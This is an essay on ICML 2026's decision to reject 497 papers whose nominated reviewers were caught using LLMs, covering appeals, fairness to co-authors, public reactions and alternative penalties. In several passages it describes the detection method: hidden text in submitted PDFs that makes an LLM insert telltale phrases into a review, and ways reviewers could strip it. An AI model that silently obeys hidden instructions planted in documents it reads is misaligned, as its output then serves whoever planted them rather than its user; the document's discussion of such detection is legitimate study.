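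Before March, many reviewers used LLMs despite the warning on the review form and the announcement by Agarwal and colleagues in December that they planned to use automated tools to look for violations. Carrying out the threat once may have made it more believable, but so far nobody has shown that it did.

A fall in the number of flagged reviews at ICML 2027 would not be enough to show that the penalty deterred breaches, since better evasion would produce the same result. The evidence would be more convincing if fewer reviewers admitted to breaches in an anonymous survey with the same questions, and if a detector that doesn't rely on hidden text also found less LLM writing. Even then, the cause might be another change between the two years, such as in the workload or the rules.

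A randomised test would be more useful than any evidence now available. ICML could remind half of its reviewers, chosen at random, that it rejected 497 papers in 2026, give the other half its usual instructions, and compare how often each group breaks the rule. ICML has shown that it can run experiments on this scale. The test would measure the effect of the reminder rather than of the whole penalty, since most reviewers will have heard about the rejections already.

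Other conferences have not supplied the missing evidence that threatening to reject papers works. NeurIPS used hidden prompts later in 2026, but The Transmitter's report gives no count of violations there, and the NeurIPS rule was different in that it let reviewers use chatbots for background research. ICLR warns reviewers for its 2027 conference that it may desk-reject all their papers over LLM-generated falsehoods or low-quality reviews, so its organisers evidently think the threat is worth making.

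Reviewers might also respond by choosing their policy more carefully. If ICML offers the choice again, someone who doubts they can review without a chatbot now has a strong reason to ask for Policy B instead of accepting either. That would mean fewer broken promises, but it could leave ICML short of reviewers for authors who want no LLMs used, since most of the reviewers under the ban in 2026 had accepted either policy.

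## Could the accused answer the charge or appeal?

ICML's public documents do not describe any chance for a reviewer to respond before the organisers rejected a paper, or any formal appeal afterwards. Reviewers may have disputed their cases privately, and some may have succeeded.

The chance to answer or appeal matters even though the hidden-phrase test was very unlikely to flag an honest review by chance. A reviewer might accept that both phrases were in the review but say that someone else put them there, or that the penalty was too heavy. In the earlier example, Ana might accept everything ICML found about Erik and still want to ask ICML to reinstate her paper.

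### What did ICML tell the authors?

Agarwal and colleagues say that software found the two phrases, a person checked the review, and ICML applied the penalties. They do not mention asking reviewers for an explanation first. The six days between the review deadline and the announcement left little time to do so. The organisers could have contacted people who submitted their reviews early, but there is no known account of them doing this.

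ICML gave authors its reasons in a comment on the rejected paper. In one such comment, copied in a forum post, ICML identified the reciprocal reviewer by their account on OpenReview, the website it uses for reviewing. It told the authors that this person had to follow Policy A, that it had found "strong evidence" of LLM use in at least one of their reviews, and that this breached peer-review ethics. The copy leaves out the end of the comment, so the authors may also have received instructions for replying.

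If the copy is accurate, ICML identified the reviewer, Erik, and the rule he had broken. Unless he had already told them, his co-authors, including his supervisor, would have learned of the accusation from the same message that rejected their paper. If he had an innocent explanation, he would have had to persuade people whose paper had just been rejected because of him.

### Could the reviewer see the evidence?

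In the part of the comment that circulated, ICML did not say which review it had flagged or what the two phrases were. It had a good reason not to tell Ana, since reviewers' assignments are confidential. But Erik had written the review and already had access to the paper, so ICML could have sent him both, with the phrases and the hidden text marked. It may have done this in a separate message, but there is no public record of one.

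Erik could have checked some of this himself, because Agarwal and colleagues explained the method in their announcement. Sören Auer, the computer scientist who criticised the later NeurIPS test, told The Transmitter that converting PDFs into Word documents made some of the hidden prompts visible. If Erik had kept the PDF and his review, he might have found the instructions this way and compared them with the review. A reviewer who hadn't saved a copy of the review might have had nothing to compare, since ICML had removed it from the system.

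Organisers can reasonably keep a test secret while people are still writing reviews. The NeurIPS committee told The Transmitter that it could not discuss its prompts in detail "without eroding the effectiveness of this intervention". At ICML, though, the review deadline had passed and the organisers had just described the method publicly. They had also drawn a separate pair of phrases for each paper, so showing Erik his pair would have revealed almost nothing about anyone else's.

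### Was there any way to appeal?

*Peer-review Ethics* explains how to report suspected misconduct and who will investigate it, but not how an accused person can reply or appeal. ICML's long FAQ on peer review also had no entry on appeals. ICML directed other questions to a contact form and warned that it might not be able to answer every email. In practice, a reviewer or co-author could write to the program chairs and ask them to reconsider their own decision.

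Some reviewers wrote to acknowledge breaking the policy. In the update of 26 March, Agarwal and colleagues thanked them and praised their "willingness to accept the outcome with integrity". These admissions are further evidence that the test worked, though the organisers did not say how many there were. They also did not mention anyone who had disputed a finding, but there may have been disputes that they had good reason to keep private.

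Searches have found no report of an appeal, its outcome or a reinstated paper. The published totals are weak evidence that few rejections, if any, were reversed. ICML's count of 497 rejected papers was unchanged in the correction of 26 March, and Kim and colleagues still reported it in September. However, they may have repeated the original count even if a few papers had been reinstated.

ICLR, another leading conference, did offer appeals that year. Its retrospective on the 2026 review process (ICLR, 2026) describes how it rejected papers that cited nonexistent work, a common error in LLM-generated text. The conference's software searched bibliographic databases and the web for each reference, but it made many mistakes. For example, it could flag a real paper because the authors had translated its title into English. Area chairs therefore checked the flagged references, and the program chairs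 then checked them all again.

| | ICML: LLM use in reviewing | ICLR: invented references |
|---|---|---|
| Where the evidence was | In a review of someone else's paper | In the rejected paper itself |
| Who could examine it | The reviewer, if they had kept a copy, and the organisers | Every author of the paper |
| People who checked each case | At least one | At least three |
| Appeal | No public mention of one | Yes, for papers flagged by mistake |

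ICLR needed an appeal process more than ICML did, because its software was much less reliable. But ICLR allowed appeals even after at least three people had checked each paper, so its organisers evidently thought mistakes were still possible. Its appeals were also easier to decide, since any author could settle one by producing the missing reference. At ICML, Ana had no evidence of her own about Erik's review.

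### Who decided?

The March announcement does not mention the ICML Oversight Committee. The rules did not require the committee to take part, since ICML's ethics page assigns investigations to the program chairs, the integrity chair "or the ICML Oversight Committee". Under ICML's *LLM Policy*, the program chairs decide what to do about a breach.

The people who set the rules also enforced them and chose the penalty. Shah, the integrity chair, ran a test that he had helped invent. It makes sense for an inventor to run a test, since few people understand its weaknesses better. There is no evidence that Shah's interest in the method affected any case, and the random draw and automatic search left little room for bias.

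Independence would have been more useful for the decisions that required judgment, such as whether a reviewer was only reporting the hidden text, whether one flagged review was enough to reject a paper, and whether any co-authors should be exempt. People who have just told the field that their method works may struggle to take seriously a complaint that it failed, even if they are trying to be fair.

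The Oversight Committee was an obvious choice to recheck the cases, because ICML's rules already allowed it to investigate. If it takes two minutes to confirm that a review contains both phrases and that the reviewer was under Policy A, the committee could have checked a random sample of 80 reviews in less than three hours and spent more time on disputed cases.

ICML's conflict-of-interest rule bars program chairs with close ties to a paper's authors from helping to decide what happens to it, and leaves the decision to the other program chairs. With 497 papers, some such ties probably existed, but the announcement does not explain how the organisers handled them. Applying the same penalty to every nominated reviewer reduced the danger of favouritism. The conflict-of-interest rule concerns ties to authors, so it does not cover an organiser's stake in the detection method.

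### Can ICML give other organisations the reviewers' names?

A rejected paper can go to another conference, but a record of misconduct could follow a reviewer for much longer. On its ethics page, ICML says it will collect the names of people it finds to have broken its ethical standards. It may share the list with conferences, journals or "other organizations" that request it "for decision-making purposes". That wording is broad enough to include a university deciding whom to hire. ICML sets no time limit and does not promise to tell people when it shares their names.

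The clause probably applies to all 506 flagged reviewers, including the 108 whose LLM use did not lead to a paper's rejection, because ICML treats any breach of the assigned policy as a violation of academic integrity. It does not apply to co-authors unless ICML finds that they broke a rule themselves. No public evidence shows that ICML has shared any of these names, but it kept some record of them, since it excluded these reviewers from its survey in July. The archived copy of the ethics page dates from 30 April, so ICML may have added the clause after the rejections.

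Conferences have a legitimate reason to share such information, because reviewers who secretly agree to accept each other's papers could otherwise do so at one conference after another. But if ICML shared only names, readers of the list couldn't tell those reviewers from someone who had used a chatbot to polish one review. ICML could at least add the number of flagged reviews.

It would be fairer for ICML to let reviewers reply before adding their names to the list, and to keep the replies with it. ICML had to decide quickly what to do about the papers, but had no such deadline for the list.

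### Was there time for a hearing?

ICML had good reasons to act quickly. Authors were due to start responding to their reviews on 24 March, and area chairs needed time to replace the reviews that ICML had deleted. The organisers also had to handle 506 reviewers while running the rest of the conference. They had little reason to expect hearings to show that any of the matches were coincidental.

But ICML could have deleted the reviews immediately and rejected the papers later. Waiting to delete a review would have left authors responding to a review that might not count. Rejecting Ana's paper was less urgent, because ICML's ordinary decisions were still six weeks away. ICML could have told her group that it intended to reject the paper, given them a week to reply, and let reviewing continue in the meantime. Reviewers would have spent some time on papers that ICML later rejected, but only about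 2% of submissions were affected.

Reading the replies would have been a bigger burden. If all 506 reviewers had replied and each reply had taken 15 minutes to consider, the program chairs and Shah would have spent about 127 hours in total, or 25 hours each. Kim and colleagues report that ICML also had 251 senior area chairs. Each of them could have read about two replies, but more people would then have learned the reviewers' names, and similar cases might have been decided differently.

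Many reviewers might also have said that they only used an LLM to polish their wording, and ICML would have had little way of knowing who was telling the truth. A reviewer could offer a chatbot's conversation history as evidence, but could delete the incriminating parts first. Someone who admitted that an LLM wrote the whole review might then have received a heavier penalty than someone who did the same and lied. ICML avoided this by refusing to consider intentions.

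This is a good reason to limit what reviewers could dispute, but a much weaker reason to stop them from pointing out errors that ICML could check in its own records.

### What could a hearing have changed?

One such error would be rejecting the wrong paper. ICML let authors correct their reviewer nominations after submission, but told them that the original nominee would still appear on the submission, although the organisers would treat the correction as replacing that entry. A paper with a corrected nomination therefore had two names on file, and anyone who used the older one could have rejected the paper because of somebody who was no longer its nominee. There is no evidence that this happened, but the organisers did confuse flagged reviewers with nominated reviewers in the first version of their announcement. Anyone whose paper was wrongly rejected in this way could have proved the mistake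 in minutes.

A hearing might also have established who used the LLM. ICML strongly encouraged first-time reviewers to find a mentor, such as their research advisor, to oversee and assist them. Suppose a doctoral student writes her first review herself and sends it to her advisor with the paper. He runs both through a chatbot and returns a revised version, which she submits. ICML could still find her in breach, but it would be unfair to put only her name on a list of people who broke ethical standards. She might be reluctant to explain what happened if her advisor co-authored the rejected paper, so she would need a way to tell the organisers in confidence.

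Confusion about the policy would usually have been a poor defence after so many reminders, and ICML could have checked any claim that the website had shown someone the wrong policy. Overwork is a more plausible excuse. In Kim and colleagues' survey, reviewers who admitted to inappropriate or borderline LLM use often blamed time pressure and too many papers. But the survey left out the 506 flagged reviewers, so there is still no systematic account of why those reviewers used LLMs.

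A reviewer's explanation that they were overworked would have made a difference only if ICML was willing to change the penalty. The published rules let the program chairs change it, but if they meant the penalty they announced in March to apply without exception, explaining would have helped the reviewer little.

Co-authors had even less to gain under that rule, because they usually had no reason to dispute the facts. They needed a chance to argue that they had chosen their reviewer responsibly. ICML had already told authors that it would not penalise "good-faith nominations" of people who turned out not to be qualified to review. It could have extended this to authors who nominated a qualified colleague and had no reason to expect a breach.

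ICML could object that an unqualified nominee causes little trouble if the organisers find out before assigning papers, whereas Erik had already submitted a review that broke the rules. ICML would also have found it hard to judge good faith fairly. Ana might have had an email reminding Erik not to use a chatbot, while an author who gave the same reminder over lunch would have had no proof. Co-authors who knew about the breach could have claimed they didn't. To avoid deciding who was telling the truth, ICML would have needed a rule that protected co-authors unless there was evidence they were involved.

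## How did researchers and commentators respond?

Most of the public reaction was about the reviewers who had used LLMs. People argued over whether ICML had been clever or heavy-handed, and whether the reviewers deserved worse, but they rarely mentioned the co-authors. No known survey asked researchers whether the rejections were fair, so it is unclear how many people held each view.

### Who supported ICML?

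Nihar Shah, the integrity chair who ran the hidden-phrase test, made the strongest claim of support. He told The Transmitter shortly before the July conference that researchers had expressed "overwhelming support" for the strategy, and that he had "hardly seen such strong support for anything" in his years of work on peer review. He thought people were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI-generated reviews without making any effort.

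Shah is not a neutral witness, and people who liked the test were probably more likely to give him their opinion than people who had just lost a paper because of it. But one of ICML's harshest critics had the same impression. Ben Recht, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, complained that "everyone is patting themselves on the back" in *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (2026), an essay that Theory of Computing Report republished six days after the announcement. So the test was probably popular, at least among researchers who talked about it publicly. We can't infer from this what they thought of the penalty, since someone could be glad that ICML caught Erik and still object to the rejection of Ana's paper.

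The same method got a worse reception at NeurIPS a few months later. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, told The Transmitter that she had found the same hidden prompt in all four papers she was reviewing, and in the organisers' version of her own paper. She called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that would not solve the larger problems with peer review, and said that people blame reviewers too much "because they are the visible point of failure". She was criticising NeurIPS, not ICML's rejections, but her point about blaming reviewers applies to both.

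Many authors would understandably welcome enforcement. In *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026*, Xz Liu, who won a Gold award for reviewing under Policy B, describes a review of one of Liu's submissions. It listed more than twenty weaknesses, several based on factual mistakes, and gave the lowest possible score with the highest possible confidence. When the authors conceded some minor points in their reply, the reviewer treated this as confirmation. ICML rejected the paper. Liu is almost certain that an LLM was involved but has no proof.

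Liu does not discuss the 497 rejections, but the post's conclusion gives them little support. Liu thinks LLMs make careful reviewers somewhat better and careless or hostile reviewers much worse, and that conferences should therefore demote or disqualify people who repeatedly write destructive reviews, whether or not they use an LLM. In March, ICML instead penalised LLM use without judging the quality of the reviews, and a single review was enough for it to reject a paper. Erik wrote five of his six reviews himself, so under Liu's approach he would probably have kept his paper, and so would Ana.

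### Did anyone want harsher penalties?

Commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, disagreed about whether the reviewers should be banned for life, according to a copy of the discussion on frontpage from about an hour after someone posted ICML's announcement. One hoped ICML had banned "these frauds" for life, as an example to future students. Others mocked the idea. One replied that most of the reviewers were probably students, who should learn from the experience without losing their careers. Another thought a lifetime ban was too much but ICML's actual response was "completely fine", because the authors could resubmit to the next conference.

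The comment about students was a guess, because ICML has not published the seniority of the reviewers it flagged. A commenter who said they had been an area chair at ICML and similar conferences found graduate students to be pretty good reviewers and remembered the worst reviews as coming from senior people.

Other commenters doubted that severe penalties work. One wrote that most sociologists think the certainty of enforcement deters crime more than the severity of punishment. If that is also true of peer review, ICML would gain more from catching more people than from punishing them more heavily, since it seems to have caught only about one in six reviewers who broke the ban.

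Catching more people may be difficult now that the method is widely known. When one commenter called the test "spent", another answered that people still fall for scam phone calls and click on links in emails despite repeated warnings. They may both be right, since a reviewer who plans to cheat can easily remove the hidden text, but one who runs out of time the night before the deadline may not think of it.

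### Why did Ben Recht object?

Of these responses, Recht's essay is the most developed criticism of the rejections. Its title is a line from Terry Gilliam's film *Brazil*, in which a clerical error leads the government to arrest an innocent man. Recht gives the organisers some credit for trying to deal with LLM-written reviews, but he thinks their attempts show that only a dramatic overhaul could fix the system.

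Recht first points out that only 74 people answered the organisers' final survey behind the two policies. He mocks the organisers for treating the inconclusive answers as a democratic reason to offer both, and later calls the whole approach "a semblance of objective quantitative social science".

He is right that 74 replies are weak evidence of what the field wanted, but the policies didn't depend on that survey as much as he implies. ICML says the idea came from discussions among the program chairs and several senior researchers before either survey. The organisers also had 150 replies to an earlier survey, and later asked 16,824 reviewers which policy they wanted. The small survey gives more reason to doubt that researchers generally approved of the framework than that a particular reviewer had accepted Policy A.

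Recht also complains that ICML's response was bureaucratic. He calls the test a "sting operation" and accuses the organisers of assuming that everyone is cheating. He ridicules them for checking every match by hand, which is a strange objection because the check protected reviewers who had only mentioned the hidden text. He compares the rejections to psychology's pursuit of high-profile frauds in the 2010s, which he thinks left the field no better off, though he gives no evidence for this.

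Recht mainly argues that the reviewing system was broken before anyone used an LLM. ICML had justified the rejections by saying that its systems would become meaningless without trust, and Recht answers that they are "already meaningless". He thinks the conference receives far too many papers to judge properly, and mostly decides which ones researchers may list on their CVs. He says organisers respond to each failure by adding more rules and work, which encourages reviewers to hand the work to LLMs. He predicts that next year, reviewers will check for hidden text before giving a paper to a chatbot.

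Recht also worries that rules make reviewing more mechanical and therefore easier for an LLM to imitate. He draws on a talk by Mel Andrews, who argued that supporters of LLM reviewing confuse two problems, the heavy burden of unpaid reviewing and its frequent failure to weed out invalid papers. Andrews thinks LLMs cannot solve the second problem, because what they write is true only by accident. Recht doesn't fully accept this, but he agrees that good reviewing requires thought that no procedure can supply. He remembers when program committees in computer science were small groups who met in person and discussed every paper. He doesn't explain how a conference with tens of thousands of submissions could return to that, and suggests only that a solution may have to come from "spontaneous order".

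If Recht is right, ICML had less trust to protect than it claimed, but that doesn't mean it should have ignored the breaches. Careers depend on acceptance even if it is partly arbitrary, so authors have good reason to want reviewers to keep their promises. For the same reason, the rejection was a real loss for Ana. Given his title, this was a natural point for Recht to make, but he never discusses the co-authors.

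Recht wrongly writes that ICML rejected every paper with a flagged reviewer among its authors. It rejected only papers for which that person was the nominated reviewer. ICML's published rules would have allowed the broader penalty. The organisers may also have contributed to his mistake. He wrote two days before they corrected their announcement, and by Agarwal and colleagues' own account, the first version described the 497 papers as "co-authored by 506 reciprocal reviewers".

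Towards the end of the essay, he also says that ICML rejected 800 of 33,000 papers. ICML flagged about 800 reviews but rejected 497 of 24,661 papers. These mistakes make the penalty look broader than it was, but they don't affect his argument that the system needed more than better enforcement.

### "They agreed to it"

The most common defence of ICML on Hacker News was that the reviewers had broken a promise. One commenter called it a straightforward case of cheating and lying. Another blamed fierce competition in the field, saying that every hour a doctoral student spends reviewing can feel like an hour taken from the next paper, and perhaps from a job or a visa. The commenter offered this as an explanation, not an excuse.

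A critic in the same thread said ICML had offered reviewers a "false choice". Reviewing is unpaid, and the critic argued that researchers can't boycott ICML because it controls access to publication. Somebody replied that the reviewers could have picked a different option on the form. This is a good answer about the LLM policy, because people who strongly preferred Policy B were not assigned to A, but it is less convincing about reviewing itself, which most nominated authors had to do for ICML to consider their paper.

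Some later commenters questioned whether ticking "I am okay with either" was a promise, since it might only mean that the person didn't care. The question applies to about two-thirds of the reviewers under Policy A. Commenters who thought ICML had assigned these reviewers at random were mostly wrong, and the signed statement on the review form is much harder to read as indifference.

Another commenter found it incredible that people would demand human reviewers for their own papers and then use an LLM to review someone else's. That would be hypocritical, but it may not have happened in many of these cases. Authors stated what they wanted for their own papers separately from what they would accept as reviewers, so a Policy A reviewer could have submitted a paper that allowed LLM use in its review. In its announcement, ICML did not say how many of the 497 papers had required Policy A.

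The copied discussion contains little about the co-authors, but one commenter pointed out that the author and the reviewer are often different people, and hoped that innocent authors would not be punished for the breach. The commenter added that newcomers can't review and need somebody else to do it. ICML's experience requirement indeed prevented a student submitting a first paper from being its nominated reviewer.

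Short summaries of the case may partly explain why so few people thought about this. The Hacker News headline said ICML had rejected the papers "because the authors used LLM in their reviews", which sounds as if all the authors had done it. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reported that ICML bans AI in reviewing, but didn't mention that Policy B allowed some uses. It also placed the rejections alongside invented citations and a publisher's retraction of 8,000 fraudulent articles. Someone who read only these summaries would reasonably assume that everyone who lost a paper had cheated.

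### What did ICML's reviewers say in July?

The July survey reached a much broader group than the forum. Kim and colleagues asked reviewers and area chairs which LLM policy they would prefer if people didn't fully comply with it, and 723 wrote an answer. The most common theme was that any policy would be extremely hard to enforce. Even those who praised the hidden-phrase test thought it was already outdated. Many wanted conferences to worry less about who used an LLM and to hold reviewers responsible for the reviews they submit.

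Some respondents suggested penalties at least as severe as ICML's, including desk rejection of a reviewer's own papers and bans of several years on reviewing or submitting. This is the best evidence that ICML's penalty had support beyond the organisers, but it is limited. The respondents proposed these penalties for reviews that were poor or clearly LLM-generated, whereas ICML penalised any detected LLM use under Policy A. The study also doesn't report how many people made these suggestions, or whether they had considered that a reviewer's papers usually have co-authors.

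Only 29 of the 723 said outright that non-compliance would change their preferred policy, and they disagreed about how. Some wanted a complete ban because they expected any permitted use to expand until LLMs were writing whole reviews. Others wanted broad permission because they thought unenforceable rules "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". ICML did act against several hundred people who broke the rules, but rejecting whole papers may also have punished honest reviewers, if any co-authors had reviewed for the conference and followed their policy.

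Some evidence suggests that many reviewers took the rules seriously. Of the 609 reviewers who explained why they hadn't used an LLM, 61.7% mentioned complying with the policy. The published results don't show whether these reviewers respected the rule or were afraid of losing a paper, so the figure can't settle whether the threat of rejection was necessary.

The survey is a poor guide to what the people affected thought. ICML excluded the reviewers it had caught and any authors who had not served as reviewers or area chairs, so Ben and Clara could not have answered unless they had also reviewed for the conference. Of the reviewers who responded, 71.7% had also submitted papers that year. A few of them may have lost a paper because of a colleague, but Kim and colleagues do not report their answers separately.

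### What did people who lost a paper say?

The clearest sign of how the reviewers reacted comes from ICML, which thanked those who had written to accept responsibility. Those who wrote may not have been typical, since reviewers who hope to publish at ICML again have a good reason to apologise to its organisers, and angry reviewers may prefer not to write to them at all.

Co-authors also had reasons to stay quiet in public. If Ana complained under her own name, she would tell future employers that ICML had rejected her paper, and anyone who knew her research group might work out that Erik was responsible. She might also need a reference from Diaz, who had suggested him. Neither Recht nor Liu mentions losing a paper in March, nor does anyone in the copied Hacker News discussion, although one commenter there quoted a rejection notice posted on Reddit.

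## What other penalties were available?

Before ICML 2026, other conferences had already rejected papers, or threatened to, because of how one author had reviewed, and their penalties also affected co-authors. Most of them were punishing people who wrote very poor reviews or none at all, whereas ICML acted on any LLM use it detected under Policy A. ICML also had milder options, some of which other conferences already used.

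### What have other conferences done?

The computer vision conference CVPR introduced its penalty for 2025, citing a dramatic rise in submissions and "deteriorating review quality". EMNLP, a computational linguistics conference, rejected papers later that year, and ICLR threatened to do the same that November. In 2026, NeurIPS required reviewers in its position-paper track to agree not to write their reviews with AI.

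| Conference | Trigger | Evidence | Papers at risk | Appeal | What the organisers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | Any detected LLM use under Policy A | Two hidden phrases and a human check | Those that nominated the reviewer | None publicly described | Rejected 497 papers |
| CVPR 2025 | Missing or "highly irresponsible" reviews | Area chair's flag, then the program chairs' judgment | The reviewer's submissions | None mentioned in the rules | Rejected 19 papers they would otherwise have accepted |
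| EMNLP 2025 | No reviews at all, despite reminders | Reviewing records | Every paper with that person as an author | Authors asked for one; organisers defended the decision | Penalised 69 reviewers |
| ICLR 2026 | Very poor reviews, such as ones with invented references | Area chairs' judgment and evidence from authors | The reviewer's submissions | None mentioned for reviewers | Reported no rejections for bad reviewing |
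| NeurIPS 2026, position papers | Using AI to write a review | No standard given for reviews | Anything the reviewer submitted to the track | None mentioned for reviewers | Reported no action against reviewers |

CVPR also banned reviewers from writing with LLMs, but its organisers thought it was "not yet possible" to be certain that an LLM had written a review, so they judged whether the review was bad enough to count as highly irresponsible. Reviewers were not penalised for misunderstanding part of a paper or disagreeing with everyone else. Under this rule, Erik, the reviewer in the five-author example, might have avoided a penalty if the chatbot's review had been competent. But if an area chair had flagged the review, CVPR could have rejected all three of his submissions instead of only Ana's.

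EMNLP had a much higher threshold for penalties. It penalised only reviewers who had at least three assigned papers, submitted none of the reviews, and never reported an emergency or delay. Of its 13,048 reviewers, 69 (0.5%) met these criteria. According to a post on CSPaper, a forum about computer science conferences, EMNLP rejected 82 papers as a penalty. EMNLP also barred these papers from the next round of submissions, so their authors had to wait longer to resubmit than Ana, who could try NeurIPS.

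When authors asked to appeal, the EMNLP organisers called the effect on co-authors "regrettable" but defended the penalty, which they had discussed for two months with the editors of ACL Rolling Review and an ethics committee. Their case for penalising co-authors was better than ICML's in one respect, because co-authors can more easily check that a colleague has submitted a review than that no chatbot helped to write it. Ana could have asked Erik to show her confirmation that he had submitted all six reviews, without seeing anything confidential.

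ICLR's reported response was much milder than its threat. ICLR ran two AI detectors on every review and told area chairs when both classified a review as entirely LLM-generated. The area chairs considered this when judging the review's quality. The organisers said they would remove reviewers from the pool for repeatedly writing poor reviews, but did not want to punish reviewers who had used an LLM for writing if their judgments were "reasonable and valid".

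The NeurIPS position-paper track took strong action only over how authors had written their own papers. It rejected 178 submissions based on results from Pangram, an AI detector. For another 123, it gave authors a chance to prove they had followed the rules, for example with the paper's version history. It normally rejected a paper without that chance if Pangram flagged at least 90% of the text. The threshold dropped to 80% if any author had another desk-rejected paper, so one author's other paper could still hurt their co-authors.

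No reviewing rules for ICML 2027 have been found. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, which applies to its next conference, allows reviewers to use LLMs if they disclose it and submit their own original assessment along with the LLM conversation. A large mismatch between that assessment and the final review counts as misrepresentation, for which ICLR may reject all the reviewer's papers or restrict future submissions. This gives organisers some evidence that doesn't depend on hidden text, but only from reviewers who admit to using an LLM. Erik had no assessment of his own to submit, so he probably wouldn't have disclosed his use of one.

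### Would a points system be fairer?

In a position paper at ICML 2026, Zhong criticises desk rejection as too blunt and proposes adding smaller penalties for the many kinds of bad reviewing that conferences now mostly ignore. These include demanding "more experiments" of every paper and refusing to reconsider after the authors have corrected a factual mistake. He compares desk rejection to a felony charge and argues that peer review also needs equivalents of misdemeanours and minor infractions.

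He proposes a shared currency, OpenReview Points, that researchers could earn at one conference and spend at another. All his values are made up for illustration:

| Earning points | Spending points |
|---|---|
| Standard review: 1 | Skip an assigned reviewing duty: 5 |
| Emergency review: 2 | Exempt a co-author from reviewing: 10 |
| Outstanding-reviewer award: 3 extra | Request another expert reviewer: 50 |
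| Serve as that extra expert: 50 | Free conference registration: 100 |

Submitting a paper might also require a deposit of 10 points. The authors would get it back if the conference accepted the paper or judged it a fair attempt. A reviewer would lose points if the other reviewers and the area chair agreed that their review was unacceptable, or might only get a warning in a less serious case.

At these rates, someone who wrote six reviews a year would need almost 17 years to earn free registration, or about 11 if they also won the award every time. Zhong proposes that conferences adjust the rates based on how many rewards they can afford.

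Reviewers could use their votes to act on grudges, so Zhong would require near-unanimous agreement among the other reviewers, confirmation by the area chair and a way to appeal. He also accepts a few mistakes, because losing points does much less damage than losing a paper. That reasoning holds for minor penalties, but mistakes would matter much more if a deduction were large enough to stop someone from submitting.

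He responds to the objection that points would favour people with more free time by saying that researchers would earn them through work and couldn't buy them or give them away. He admits that well-supported researchers would still earn points more easily, but the conference would get more reviews in return. Newcomers would start with some points and a period of lighter penalties. Organisers could make points expire if people accumulated so many that the points lost their value.

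He also concedes that the system would work best if several major conferences adopted it, though they rarely adopt shared policies. ACL Rolling Review comes closest to a shared system, because it handles reviewing for several conferences and already carries some penalties from one submission round to the next.

If ICML had been part of such a system, Erik might have earned five points for his honest reviews and lost 20 for the one he used a chatbot for, while Ana's paper went ahead. The loss would have mattered later, when he wanted to lead a paper or skip some reviewing. Zhong would require deposits from a paper's lead authors, so Erik's lost points need not have stopped Ana from submitting again. But a researcher who is usually a middle author would have less to fear from losing points.

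The proposal is untested, and Zhong's three case studies come from his own reviewing. It also wouldn't have helped ICML in March 2026, when no such points existed. But ICML had several ways to graduate its penalties without points.

### Could ICML have penalised only the reviewer?

ICML could have let Ana's paper continue and banned Erik from submitting to the 2027 conference. Ana, Ben, Clara and Diaz would have kept their chance of publication, and Erik might well have lost more than he did. If he planned to submit three papers again, a one-year ban would block all three instead of one.

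The ban would not deter everyone. A doctoral student about to leave research has little reason to care about next year's conference, and Erik might think a publication this year was worth missing the next. The ban could also hurt new co-authors, who might have started a project with him before learning that he couldn't submit it to ICML. But unlike Ana, they could find out before submitting and either plan for another conference or wait a year.

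Erik could get around the ban by leaving his name off a paper, though he would lose the credit and his co-authors would break ICML's authorship rules. He could more easily submit elsewhere, which conferences could prevent by sharing records. CVPR, for example, announced that it would privately give organisers of related conferences data on each reviewer's lateness and review quality. A ban across several conferences would be a much heavier penalty, so Erik should at least be able to answer the accusation first. For a ban at ICML alone, the organisers would mainly need to keep a list and check new submissions against it.

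A ban on reviewing would be a poor substitute for rejecting papers. Someone who used a chatbot because they had no time to review might welcome it, and other people would have to do their share. If ICML had removed all 506 flagged reviewers, it would have needed to replace roughly 2,700 reviews, at an average of 5.2 per reviewer. Removing people makes sense when their reviews are useless, but Erik wrote five of his properly.

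### Could the authors have removed his name?

Some authors at EMNLP asked to remove the reviewer from the author list after the organisers rejected their papers. The organisers say they seriously considered it, but they and the ethics committee concluded that it would violate the authorship guidelines of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). ACL does allow some authors to be removed, even after the deadline for the final version. Presumably the removals were refused here because these reviewers had done enough of the research to deserve credit, as Erik had.

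If ICML allowed Erik to be removed from the author list anyway, Ana would keep her paper and Erik would lose a publication. That seems like the right result, but the paper would misrepresent who did the work. Diaz could also pressure a junior colleague to give up deserved authorship, even if that person disputed the accusation.

Research groups could also exploit the rule by adding someone who had contributed nothing, nominating that person to review, and dropping the name if anything went wrong. ICLR's organisers have a similar worry about their limit on how many papers people can submit without a qualified reviewer among the authors. They acknowledge that it encourages qualified researchers to offer themselves as authors on work they didn't do.

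Late changes to author lists also make more work for organisers, who use the lists to keep reviewers away from papers by people they know. Erik's friends would still have a conflict of interest in reviewing his work if his name were removed from it. CVPR bans adding or removing authors after its submission deadline to avoid undeclared conflicts.

### Could the co-authors have supplied another reviewer?

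ICML could have told Ana's group to provide a replacement review from someone qualified within a week or lose their paper. This would have come closest to repairing the damage, because deleting Erik's chatbot review had left another author's paper one review short. Ana and Ben might have been too inexperienced to write the replacement, but Diaz could have done it. The extra work would then have fallen on the person who suggested Erik and had the most influence over him.

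From October 2026, ACL Rolling Review requires a nominated reviewer who can't do the work because of an emergency, such as illness, to find a qualified and willing replacement in time. Otherwise, it will reject the papers that depend on that reviewer. The rule is designed for emergencies, not misconduct, but it shows that a major reviewing service considers replacements practical.

The number of missing reviews was manageable. ICML flagged 795 reviews, and at least 108 of them came from people who were not the nominated reviewer for any active paper. Authors would therefore have had to supply at most 687 reviews, or about 1.4 for each of the 497 rejected papers. If two papers had the same nominated reviewer, their authors could have shared the work.

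Waiting for the replacement would have caused delays, since authors were due to start answering their reviews six days after the announcement. ICML could have handled this by withholding the reviews of Ana's paper until the replacement arrived. NeurIPS used this kind of pressure in 2025. According to CSPaper, if a reviewer missed the deadline, the reviewer and their co-authors lost access to the reviews of their own paper until the work was finished. This also penalises co-authors, but they lose a few days of preparation instead of the paper, and they can do something to end the penalty.

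The main weakness is that this penalty would do little to deter Erik. If ICML caught him using a chatbot, his supervisor, Diaz, would write the review and Erik's paper would survive. Erik might not enjoy explaining this to Diaz, but a group that didn't care about reviewing could accept having to write a replacement review whenever a member was caught. Diaz might also remove the hidden text and then use a chatbot.

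ICML could have addressed the first problem by combining the replacement with a one-year ban for Erik. He would have faced a serious personal penalty, and the author who was missing a review would have received one. A paper would have been rejected only if its remaining authors refused to help or none of them was qualified. If none was qualified, ICML could have accepted a volunteer from outside the paper. Area chairs would have needed to check the new reviewers for conflicts of interest, but they were already looking for replacements for the deleted reviews.

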